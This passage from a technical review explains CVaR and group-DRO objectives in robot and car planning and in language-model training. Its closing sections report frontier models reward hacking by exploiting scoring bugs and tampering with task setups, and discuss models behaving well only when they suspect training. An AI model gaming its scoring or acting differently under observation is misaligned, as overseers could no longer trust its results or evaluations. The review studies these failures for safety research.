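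The penalty in step 5 nearly eliminates candidates that exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.6, a candidate with a CVaR of 0.7 gets a penalty of 7. At the settings Yin and colleagues used, this divides its weight by e²⁰, or about 500 million. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the planner still produces an action, because the weights depend only on differences in cost. The planner doesn't check the CVaR of the averaged plan. Averaging a plan that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right could produce a plan that hits the obstacle.

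In simulation, the car drove 100 laps of a 10.9-meter track with ten obstacles. It had 80% fewer collisions than it did under ordinary path-integral control, with about the same lap time. The reduction was at least 50% for every type of disturbance tested, including sudden jumps in the car's state. Yin and colleagues then drove a real 1/28-scale car for ten laps with each controller.

| Controller | Collisions per lap | Lap time |
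|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path-integral control | 20.3 | 7.11 s |
| With a CVaR limit | 9.0 | 7.38 s |

CVaR cut collisions by more than half and made laps only 4% slower, but the car still collided nine times per lap, or more than once per second. The car also had unusually good position data, because ten external cameras tracked it.

The planner updates less often when it simulates more runs. On one graphics card, it evaluated 102,400 runs per cycle at 81.6 cycles per second, 307,200 at 44.3, and 512,000 at 27.8. With 300 runs per candidate and α = 0.1, the tail contains 30 runs. If a disturbance affects one run in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of a candidate's 300 runs will include it.

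### Planning for what other drivers might do

Other drivers choose between distinct maneuvers, so random noise is a poor model of their behavior. Suppose an automated car has to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, and another car may either yield or keep going. A branch planner produces a plan with one shared opening, used until the other driver's choice is clear, and a separate continuation for each maneuver. Only the opening has to suit both possibilities, so the car can be less cautious than if it had to follow a single path that was safe in every case.

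An ordinary branch planner weights the cost of each branch by the predicted probability of the other car's maneuver. *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) uses CVaR instead, which can raise the weight of a branch with probability p to as much as p/α. If the predictor gives the other car a 20% chance of not yielding, and that branch is the more costly one, its weight rises to 50% at α = 0.4 and to 100% at α = 0.2 or below. At 100%, the part of the plan shared by all branches accounts only for a driver who doesn't yield. This protects the car when the predictor underestimates the probability of a dangerous maneuver.

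Zhang and colleagues simulated two left turns. Each involved two other cars with two possible maneuvers each, which made four branches. They started the automated car from 500 slightly different states. The algorithm converged in 100% of cases for one turn, taking 25.9 milliseconds on average, and in 99.8% for the other, taking 53.1 milliseconds. This is fast enough for the car, which replans every 100 milliseconds. An earlier method that turned the worst case into additional constraints took 1.3 and 1.5 seconds.

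The paper provides less evidence about safety. In one simulated drive, the car slowed down and merged behind another vehicle in case a third one didn't yield. It drove slower than with the ordinary branch planner for the first three seconds and then faster, until the speeds matched after seven seconds. A smaller α made the car more cautious. However, the third vehicle did yield, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the car knew every driver's intention after one second. They report convergence, computing times and example trajectories but no collision rates, so it is unclear how many crashes CVaR would prevent.

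### A safety filter that switches to CVaR

Applying CVaR at every step can make a car keep an unnecessarily large distance from pedestrians. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) applies CVaR only when the safety margin shrinks. A safety filter changes each command from an ordinary MPC planner as little as possible to keep the car at least 3 m from pedestrians. The filter limits how fast the car may approach them, and the limit becomes stricter as the gap closes.

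The normal filter treats measured positions as exact and penalizes small violations rather than forbidding them. The CVaR filter draws ten possible positions for the car and ten for the pedestrian, and limits the average over the worst 5% of the 100 combinations. A monitor selects which filter to use. It counts a step as bad if the command doesn't exceed the filter's requirement by a set margin, and allows one bad step in any five. Chang and colleagues proved that, with a margin of 1, four good steps can make up for a bad one that misses the requirement by up to 3.8. The "quality trigger" switches to the CVaR filter as soon as no more bad steps are allowed. The "feasibility trigger" switches only if the normal filter also fails to find a solution.

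In the hardest test, the car had to avoid three pedestrians whose positions were uncertain by up to 5 m in each direction. A run succeeded if the car always stayed more than 2.8 m away from them. The table gives results from 300 simulated runs.

| Filter | Successful runs | Closest distance | Distance from planned route | Steps without a solution | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 11.9% | 22.4 ms |
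| CVaR at every step | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 15.2% | 56.2 ms |
| Feasibility trigger | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 15.8% | 24.2 ms |
| Quality trigger | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 16.1% | 25.7 ms |

Switching kept most of the CVaR filter's advantage with less than half the computing time and smaller detours. In a related test across all scenarios, the CVaR filter was active in about 1% of steps with the feasibility trigger and less than 3% with the quality trigger. The last four columns cover only successful runs, so steps without a solution may have been more common in the runs that failed.

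These results are weak evidence for CVaR itself. The normal filter ignored the uncertainty in positions, so any filter that allowed for it might have done much better. The paper's formulation also requires each of the 100 combinations to satisfy the limit set for the average of the worst five. That average must then satisfy the limit too, so the CVaR condition adds nothing. The filter therefore guards against the worst sample, which may explain why it kept the car almost twice as far away as the 5.8 m that Chang and colleagues wanted. A better test would give several filters the same samples and vary only the risk measure.

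### Rough terrain

*STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses nested CVaR to plan off-road routes for wheeled and legged robots. The system was tested in a cave, a mine and the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces. It maps the ground with laser scanners and estimates hazards such as steps, slopes and slippery areas in each cell of the map. It then combines these hazards into a cost, calculates the CVaR of that cost, and plans a low-risk long-range route and a short-range path that the robot can physically follow. Changing α makes the whole system more or less cautious. The hazard estimates mostly come from hand-written rules, such as treating a cell without measurements as a possible hole.

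A robot can also learn these costs. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (Dong, Papalia and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on simulated drives to predict how much a patch of terrain will deform a vehicle's tires, which is a sign of possible damage. The network predicts a distribution of deformation for every angle of approach, since a rock may be smooth on one side and sharp on the other. The planner multiplies the CVaR of this distribution by the vehicle's speed and adds the result to the cost of a route, so the vehicle slows down before risky obstacles.

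The planner was tested in a simulated boulder field 40 m across, with 1,500 obstacles and 100 starting positions. All vehicles had a speed limit of 4 m/s.

| Risk estimate | Crossed without damage |
|---|---|
| CVaR, smooth function of the angle (their method) | 91% |
| CVaR, angle as an ordinary network input | 85% |
| CVaR, angle ignored | 73% |
| Height of the obstacles, no CVaR | 73% |

CVaR did no better than a simple height rule when the model ignored the angle of approach, so the information in the predictions mattered more than using CVaR. None of the planners used the average of the same predictions, so the experiment can't show how much CVaR contributed.

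Dong and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot that had to choose between two paths. With their method, it took the safe path in all five trials, while with the height rule it took the risky path in three of five. The risky obstacle existed only on the robot's map, which the researchers had built in advance.

*EVORA* (2023) reports field tests of a related method that predicts how well a robot's wheels will grip and simulates its motion using the CVaR of that grip. The robot also avoids terrain unlike its training data, which improved its success rate and reduced the need for human intervention. But the system first has to recognize the type of terrain, so it may fail if a change in lighting or season makes the surroundings look too unfamiliar.

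Better predictions and attention to risk can make a robot safer and faster. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained an off-road system on expert drives to predict costs and safe speeds, along with their uncertainty. The system also fills in parts of the map that the sensors can't see. In tests on real hardware, combining map filling with risk estimation reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased speed by 5%. Some of that improvement may come from the better map rather than the treatment of risk.

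### Maneuvers missing from the prediction

CVaR gives no weight to a maneuver that the predictor leaves out, just as it gives none to a failure missing from a training sample. If the predictor leaves out a U-turn by the other car, the plan's CVaR is the same whether the U-turn would be harmless or cause a crash. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) acknowledges this dependence on the model for its own CVaR driving controller, whose limit on the probability of a violation holds only "under the belief model".

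Distributionally robust planners limit the highest CVaR over a set of distributions around the prediction. Hakobyan and Yang use a Wasserstein ball, which lets the other vehicles' predicted positions shift. In their simulation, a car followed a racetrack with two other moving vehicles and predicted their movements from its latest 20 observations. When one vehicle abruptly changed direction, the car with an ordinary CVaR limit at α = 0.05 collided with it. The robust version avoided both vehicles and completed the lap with each of three ball sizes. A larger ball kept the car further from the obstacles and increased its lap time from 105.3 to 110.3 seconds.

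The experiment, which covers only one track and two obstacles, shows that a robust limit can compensate for moderate prediction errors. Hakobyan and Yang chose their preferred ball size by comparing the results, which a designer can't do for a situation that hasn't happened yet. Each plan took almost 0.7 seconds to compute, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds, though they see potential for real-time use. A small ball allows for a car being slightly away from its predicted position, but not for one arriving from an unexpected direction.

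A larger ball restricts the planner more. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) shows this for a robust chance constraint in automated driving, which it rewrites as the requirement that CVaR plus σ/α be at most zero. The constant σ reflects how far the true distribution may be from the samples. The extra margin σ/α grows as the designer guards against rarer outcomes, from 10σ at α = 0.1 to 100σ at α = 0.01.

### When no plan meets the limit

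Sometimes no available action satisfies the limit, for example because a pedestrian could be almost anywhere in front of the car. In Hakobyan and Yang's simulation, the planner with the ordinary CVaR limit had no feasible plan once the other vehicle swerved into the car's path. In Chang and colleagues' hardest test, the filters failed to find a solution in 12% to 18% of steps, even in successful runs. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of computing time rather than a limit that couldn't be met, but it is often impossible to tell which when the solver runs 20 to 50 times per second.

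The planner then needs another way to choose an action. Dixit and colleagues relax the risk limits when necessary but still penalize CVaR. They also give the robot recovery behaviors for when it is already in trouble, such as tilted on top of rubble. Relaxing the limits lets the robot act, but it removes the guarantee when the danger is greatest. Chang and colleagues' guarantee also requires the car to start in a safe state and have a feasible action available. They note that changing the controller cannot restore safety from some unsafe states.

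A car can also satisfy a strict limit by barely moving. Cars using the fixed-limit filter usually did this in the intersection experiments of Li, Yu and colleagues. Stopping in moving traffic can itself be dangerous.

Stricter CVaR limits don't always improve driving. Yin and colleagues found that a limit of 0.5 at α = 0.1 made overall performance worse, and they recommend loosening it to 0.6 at α = 0.3. They attribute the worse performance to CVaR's time inconsistency, since the planner focuses on risk as estimated at the current moment.

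### Tests on real vehicles

None of these studies documents a deployed driving system that uses CVaR. Zhang and colleagues, Hakobyan and Yang, and Chang and colleagues tested their driving methods only in simulation, and Chang and colleagues list road tests as a next step. Yin and colleagues used a very small real car on a closed track. The off-road work has gone furthest, testing full-size robots in caves and mines, where a failure usually damages the robot rather than injuring a bystander.

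There are also too few simulation runs to measure rare failures. In a scenario designed to be difficult, the car with the quality trigger came too close to a pedestrian in about 12 of 300 runs. Even 300 runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that scenario was below about 1%.

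## Tail and worst-group objectives for language models

"Worst group" and "tail" can each have several meanings for a language model, whereas a planner that applies CVaR to a car's next few seconds has one set of outcomes to rank. A language model receives many unrelated prompts and can answer each in many ways, and its developers train it in several stages on different kinds of data. The worst group may be a source of text, a kind of preference or a set of difficult problems. The tail may consist of bad prompts or of bad responses to ordinary prompts.

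### Choosing the mix of pretraining data

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The collection combines sources such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and its designers must decide how much of each to include. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to choose these proportions, treating each source as a group.

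Ordinary group DRO would work badly here, because some kinds of text stay hard to predict however long a model trains on them. DoReMi therefore compares each source's loss with what another model has achieved:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model by group DRO, using each source's excess loss, which is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the reference model's.
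3. Average the source weights over this training run.
4. Train a large model by ERM on data drawn in those proportions.

Suppose the second model has a loss of 3.00 on chat logs and 1.00 on code, while the reference model has losses of 2.98 and 0.90. DoReMi gives code more weight, even though chat logs have the higher loss, because code has the higher excess loss (0.10 compared with 0.02). The reference model's loss on each source roughly estimates that source's irreducible loss.

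Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set the proportions of training data from each source for a model with 8 billion. On The Pile, which has 22 sources, the share of general web pages rose from about 11% to about 61%. The large model's average accuracy on a range of tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default proportions, and it matched the default model's accuracy with 2.6 times fewer training steps. These are gains in average performance, and the large model never trains on a worst-case objective.

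However, *Aioli* (2024) later compared several methods for choosing proportions, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat drawing equally from every source. The existing methods' average test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 6.9 points worse than with equal sampling. Simple balancing is therefore a strong competitor here, as it was for image classifiers. Grouping text by source is also a poor way to prevent catastrophic failures, because the text that teaches a model something dangerous may be a tiny part of any source.

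### Robust preference optimization

After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on human comparisons between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without fitting a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let

m = β · [log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before tuning and β is a constant. The margin m is high if tuning has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), and DPO minimizes its average.

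If most of the preference comparisons come from people with similar tastes, the average loss mainly reflects those tastes. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) replaced the average with the worst case over a ball of distributions around the data. Their KL version weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), the same exponential tilt used in supervised learning. Their Wasserstein version adds a penalty if the loss changes steeply when the data change slightly. *DRO-REBEL* (2025) applies Wasserstein, KL and chi-square balls to REBEL, which uses squared-error regression to fit differences in log-probability to differences in reward.

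Both papers mainly tested their methods on simulated changes in preferences. For example, a reward might combine scores for several emotions or aspects of quality, and the model trains on preferences from one combination and is tested on another. The robust versions generally did better than the ordinary ones after these shifts, and *DRO-REBEL* found the chi-square ball the most consistent. But these tests only change the importance of qualities that the training data already cover, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would handle new kinds of users or requests.

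Robustness also requires more data. According to *DRO-REBEL*, if the ball is large enough to guarantee that it contains the true distribution, the bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a smaller ball without that guarantee.

Wrong labels cause the same difficulty as in classification. If an annotator swaps the two responses in a pair by mistake, the loss changes from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), which is higher by exactly m. The KL version therefore multiplies the pair's weight by e^(m/τ). With m = 2 and τ = 1, this factor is 7.4, so if 5% of otherwise similar pairs have swapped labels, they receive 28% of the weight.

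Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, deal with swapped labels by tilting the weights in the opposite direction, so that high-loss pairs count for less. Like trimming in DORO, this protects against errors but can also discount valid data, in this case from people whose real preferences differ from the majority's.

### Fine-tuning on the lowest-reward responses

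RLHF uses a reward model r(x, y), fitted to human preferences, to score complete responses. The language model is the policy, each token is an action, and each response is a run. To keep the policy close to its starting point, training subtracts a penalty and maximizes the average of

G = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) optimized the CVaR of returns instead of the average. They argue that even when RLHF limits average harmfulness, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Their method applies the CVaR policy gradient to the responses with the lowest returns in each batch.

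To avoid blindness to success, Chaudhary and colleagues start with a model already tuned on positive or non-toxic text and adapt Greenberg and colleagues' gradual schedule.

They tested the method on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. One task was to complete movie reviews in a positive tone, and the others were to complete online text without toxicity. Automatic classifiers scored the completions. In the GPT-2 results they plot, the risk-averse policy beat ordinary RLHF across the whole range of prompts, with the largest advantage on the most negative or toxic ones, so improving the tail did not visibly lower average reward.

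A higher reward does not always mean a better response, though. One of their prompts is a review that calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The continuation from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50. The risk-averse policy's continuation scored 0.69 by calling the acting fantastic and saying that the reviewer wanted to watch the movie over and over. The sentiment is positive, as the task required, but the review now contradicts itself.

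### Rare prompts and rare responses

In that method, responses to different prompts compete for places in the tail. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead apply CVaR to the responses to each prompt separately and average the results over prompts:

maximize E_x[CVaR_α(G(x, Y))], where Y is a random response to x.

They attribute this objective to Chaudhary and colleagues as well, but the formulas in the earlier paper rank all the responses in a batch together.

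The difference matters for rare failures. Suppose a harmful response costs 100 and any other response costs nothing. In one model, a single prompt out of 1,000 always produces a harmful response. In another, every prompt produces one once in 1,000 attempts. At α = 0.01, the objectives compare as follows:

| Objective | One prompt in 1,000 always fails | Every prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts |
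|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.1 | 10 |
| CVaR of all responses together | 10 | 10 |

Averaging the prompts' CVaRs hides the first kind of failure, such as when an unusual request reliably elicits dangerous instructions. The bad prompt has a CVaR of 100, but it makes up only 0.1% of prompts, so it adds no more to this average than to the ordinary one. Applying CVaR a second time, to the prompts' CVaRs, would raise the value in the first column to 10.

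For costs, CVaR over all responses is never lower than the average of the CVaRs computed separately for each prompt, because it allows every reweighting of responses that the per-prompt version allows and can also move weight between prompts. But it can put that weight on prompts for which even the best available response has a low reward, much as a group with a high irreducible loss can receive most of the weight in group DRO. Comparing only responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

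### A policy with an adjustable risk level

A policy trained for one α can't adjust its caution to a new use. Liu and colleagues train a single policy that takes α as an input, so that its operator can choose the risk level for each request. Each training round has five steps:

1. Draw eight prompts and pair each with a risk level of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt.
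3. Use a small network to predict a threshold η for each prompt and risk level.
4. Give each response the value η − (η − G)₊/α.
5. Update the policy to increase the average value, and update the threshold network for the same purpose.

The value in step 4 comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, rewritten for rewards.

To make the policy depend on the level α, a separate small network mixes five sets of small changes to the model's attention layers in proportions set by α. This adds about 1% to the parameters of a 70-million-parameter model and about 8% to its training time. Stating α in the prompt worked less well.

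Blending the outputs of two policies trained at neighboring levels also worked less well. For example, suppose one policy almost always answers overcautiously and the other almost always answers unsafely, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. Blending their logits (the scores that determine each response's probability) evenly raises the chance of a balanced answer to only about 5%.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy at levels it had not seen in training. They generated 64 responses to each prompt and averaged the lowest scores (the lowest 13 at α = 0.2). The Safe-RLHF task concerns harmful requests, and its score is a negated harmfulness measure. The IMDB score is the probability of positive sentiment, and the toxicity score is the negated probability that a response is toxic. Higher scores are better in every column.

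| Policy (Pythia-70M) | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | IMDB, α = 0.2 | IMDB, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

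The policies trained at a single level use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. Training at α = 0.1 gave much better tails than training at 0.9, which is close to training on the average. On IMDB, the policy trained at 0.9 had a worse tail than the model before fine-tuning. The adjustable policy did about as well as separate policies trained for each test level. When another language model compared their responses for safety on Safe-RLHF, the separate policies won slightly more often, in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons.

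### What the results leave uncertain

These scores make it hard to judge how much a policy loses from more cautious training. At α = 0.8, which counts the worst 80% of responses, the more cautious policy, trained at α = 0.1, scored 0.10 lower on IMDB than the one trained at α = 0.9. The standard deviations are about 0.25, so the difference may be noise. On the other two tasks, the more cautious policy scored higher even at α = 0.8. But the Safe-RLHF score measures only harmlessness, so a policy could do well by refusing to answer. The penalty for moving away from the original model discourages this, but measuring how much usefulness the policy lost would require a helpfulness score.

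Liu and colleagues tested five single-level policies at four values of α on three tasks, giving 60 scores per model size. Within each task, every score for the 2.8-billion-parameter model is higher than the matching score for the 70-million-parameter model by the same amount: 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on toxicity. For an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tested only on Safe-RLHF, the differences are all 0.11 or 0.12. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce such regular differences. Until someone explains or reproduces these figures, they are weak evidence that the method works at larger scales.

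Even if the method scales, the experiments concern fairly common failures. The lowest α in training was 0.1, so the objective covered the worst tenth of responses. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous response, a sample of 32 responses contains one only about 0.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error at levels between those used in training, but the bound grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the lowest level in the range. A policy for very rare failures would therefore need many more responses and more closely spaced levels.

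They acknowledge that automatic scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgment and that nobody has a general rule for choosing α. A user could also raise an adjustable α to make the model less cautious. They recommend limiting users to a tested range in high-stakes applications, and adding safety filters and human oversight.

### Group DRO over difficulty levels

Reasoning models train on problems whose answers a program can check. A standard method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a "group" of several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

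Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combined GRPO with group DRO. Their DRO groups are ten difficulty levels based on pass@8, which is how often at least one of eight recent attempts at a problem was correct. The levels run from 0 (solved least often) to 9 (solved most often). Problems move between levels as the model improves, with a small buffer at each boundary so that chance results don't move them back and forth.

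They tested two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average of the training loss at each level. It multiplies the advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with that average, much like the group weights in group DRO. Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model generates at each level, while keeping the overall average at four per problem.

The theory behind Rollout-GDRO is that the number of answers per problem should be proportional to the square root of the gradient variance. Suppose two levels have the same number of problems, but one has nine times the variance of the other. With an average of four answers per problem, the best split is two at the lower-variance level and six at the higher-variance one. The combined variance is then 20% lower than with four answers for every problem.

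The models were Qwen3 base models trained on about 14,100 mathematics problems. Their pass@8 scores on tests of mathematics and science, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The average relative gains were 10.6% for Prompt-GDRO and 10.1% for Rollout-GDRO, or 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so part of the differences may be due to luck.

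### Worst-group protection or better use of training

The scores in that table are averages over test problems, so they don't show whether the hardest group improved. Panaganti and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy only on the MATH benchmark, in what they call a toy study. With a single attempt per problem, it was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a class-based version of group DRO, and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. Prompt-GDRO's gain of almost 6 points over GRPO is encouraging, but it comes from one small experiment.

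Most of the other evidence points to a better use of training effort. Prompt-GDRO moved weight toward levels 6 to 8, where at least one of eight attempts is usually correct, rather than toward the problems the model almost never solved. This may be sensible for teaching mathematics, because when all of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. No weight can then produce a useful gradient from the rewards. The CVaR policy gradient has the same difficulty when every run in the tail has the same return.

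The loss that sets the weights also differs from the failure rate. It comes from the GRPO objective, in which the advantages for each problem average zero. By the paper's formulas, the advantage term is therefore zero for every problem just before an update, whether the model always solves it or never does, and only a small penalty for differing from the starting model remains. The advantage term differs between problems only as the policy changes during the update. A group can therefore have a high loss even if the model does not do badly on it.

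Rollout-GDRO supports the same interpretation, because it gave almost the same average gain without increasing the weight on any difficulty level's loss. Its allocation of answers across problems reduced the estimated standard error of the training signal by 23% to 37%, compared with generating the same number of answers for every problem.

Concentrating on problems that the model can nearly solve makes sense for improving general reasoning, but an objective meant to prevent catastrophes must also cover the cases where the model always fails. Panaganti and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and leave adversaries that target safety and risk to future research.

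### Scale and use by developers

The largest models in the DoReMi, risk-conditioning and reasoning experiments have 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Chaudhary and colleagues used has 6 billion. None of these papers reports that a developer has used such an objective to train a frontier model. Some of the research did come from developers, as most of the DoReMi team worked at Google and Panaganti and colleagues work at Tencent. Companies publish few details of how they train their most capable models, so some may use related methods without disclosing it.

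## Minority-group errors and catastrophic failures of AI systems

Group DRO has its best results on groups that make up about 1% of the training data, such as blond men in CelebA (0.85%) and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds (1.2%). A failure that occurs once in a million uses is about ten thousand times rarer. It can still matter, because a language model that answers a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 such failures in that time.

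Training on tail losses can reduce a failure directly only if it meets four requirements:

1. The training data or training runs contain the failure.
2. The loss or reward marks it as bad.
3. It is common or costly enough to affect the objective at the chosen α.
4. What the model learns from it carries over to new inputs.

The table compares a minority group with a rare dangerous answer.

| | Blond men in CelebA | Dangerous answer to one request in a million |
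|---|---|---|
| Expected number in 100,000 examples | About 850 | 0.1 |
| Marked as bad | Yes, the hair-color label shows the error | Only if the reward model recognizes the danger |
| Largest share of the weight in CVaR at α = 0.01 | 85% | 0.01% |
| New inputs | More photographs of the same kind | Possibly a new kind of request, or one designed by an attacker |

A very high cost can make up for the small weight, but not for a failure that the sample doesn't contain.

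### When misbehavior earns a high score

CVaR concentrates on the outcomes with the lowest rewards, so it can't correct a failure that receives a high reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents such failures in models from several developers. On automatically scored tasks, some models achieved impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task's setup. When asked, the models showed that they knew users did not want this.

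*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from one of these tests. With the original instructions, 80% of attempts involved cheating. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered this to 70%, while asking for only the methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. The problem has continued in newer models. According to Rogero, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on a set of software tasks more often than any other public model tested in the same way.

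Training on CVaR could make exploits more common. Suppose a coding model makes ten attempts at a task. Six honest successes and one exploit score 1, and three honest failures score 0. At α = 0.3, CVaR is the average score of the three failures, which is 0. The exploit is outside this tail, so the objective doesn't discourage it. If the model replaced its honest failures with exploits, CVaR would rise to 1. Ordinary training has the same fault, because the average would also rise, from 0.7 to 1. Fixing either objective requires a scoring method that doesn't reward exploits.

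### Why searching for bad inputs may not be enough

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that training for average performance can fail to control rare events that cause great harm. Its example is an AI assistant that suggests actions for engineering projects and must never suggest one that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. An assistant that did so for one project in ten billion would have practically the same average performance as one that never did.

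The usual remedy for catastrophic failures is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause catastrophic behavior and developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Users may try inputs that the red team didn't consider, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and a capable model may deliberately behave well when it suspects that it is in training. The red team may also not find any catastrophic inputs if they are rare enough.

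The Center therefore wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 features inside the model are active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. Such estimates can be badly wrong when the features aren't independent. In one of the Center's examples, a network calculates the same yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

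These methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments up to that time, and the Alignment Research Center didn't know how to build a sufficiently reliable detector of catastrophic actions. Its case against relying on search is therefore stronger than its case for an alternative. But the argument shows only that an unsuccessful search proves little, so developers can still train on the examples that a successful search finds.

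### Producing bad responses in order to train against them

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces that response in training. As the model improves, it produces fewer of them, and progress slows. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use a second language model to keep producing bad responses. Their method, RePULSe, repeats four steps:

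1. Generate responses to a set of prompts with the second model.
2. Train the second model to produce each response in proportion to p(y | x) · exp(−β · r(x, y)), where p is the main model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is a constant.
3. Generate ordinary responses with the main model.
4. Update the main model to increase the average reward of its own responses and to lower the probability of the second model's low-reward ones.

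The formula in step 2 is the same exponential tilt that gives the worst-case distribution in a KL ball. If one response in 10,000 has a reward of −5 and all others have a reward of 5, the bad response makes up 69% of the tilted distribution at β = 1. CVaR at α = 0.01 could raise its weight to at most 1%. However, the second model can learn to produce a bad response only if it first finds similar ones.

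Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. They also tested REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that samples only from the main model. In a small experiment, a language model continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a bad output, usually a swear word. PPO and REINFORCE lowered this probability quickly, then reduced it little further. RePULSe lowered it much more, with almost no difference in average reward.

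They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe needs two sets of responses for each update, so they gave it half as many updates to keep the total number of responses the same for every method. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad responses, especially where bad responses were rarest. It also appeared more resistant to an automated attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt, though they tested this on only ten prompts.

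The comparison doesn't show whether RePULSe is better than training on CVaR, because Zhao and colleagues did not train a model to optimize CVaR. They did use it to measure the results, and reached similar conclusions. They consider the risk-averse fine-tuning of Chaudhary and colleagues a variant of the version that samples only from the main model.

RePULSe's advantage also depended on training close to convergence. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, methods that made twice as many updates did much better. Catastrophic failures are usually rare, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the second model may have too little to learn from if the original model rarely misbehaves.

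The experiments also can't measure very low failure rates. Each evaluation of the larger model used 10,000 responses. Even if none of them were bad, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.03%, or 300 failures per million responses.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still provide information if the evaluator measures how close the model came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given prompt produces a harmful response. Many prompts that a model almost always refuses still have a small chance of success. Their method forecasts the highest p among a much larger number of prompts:

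1. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set.
3. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

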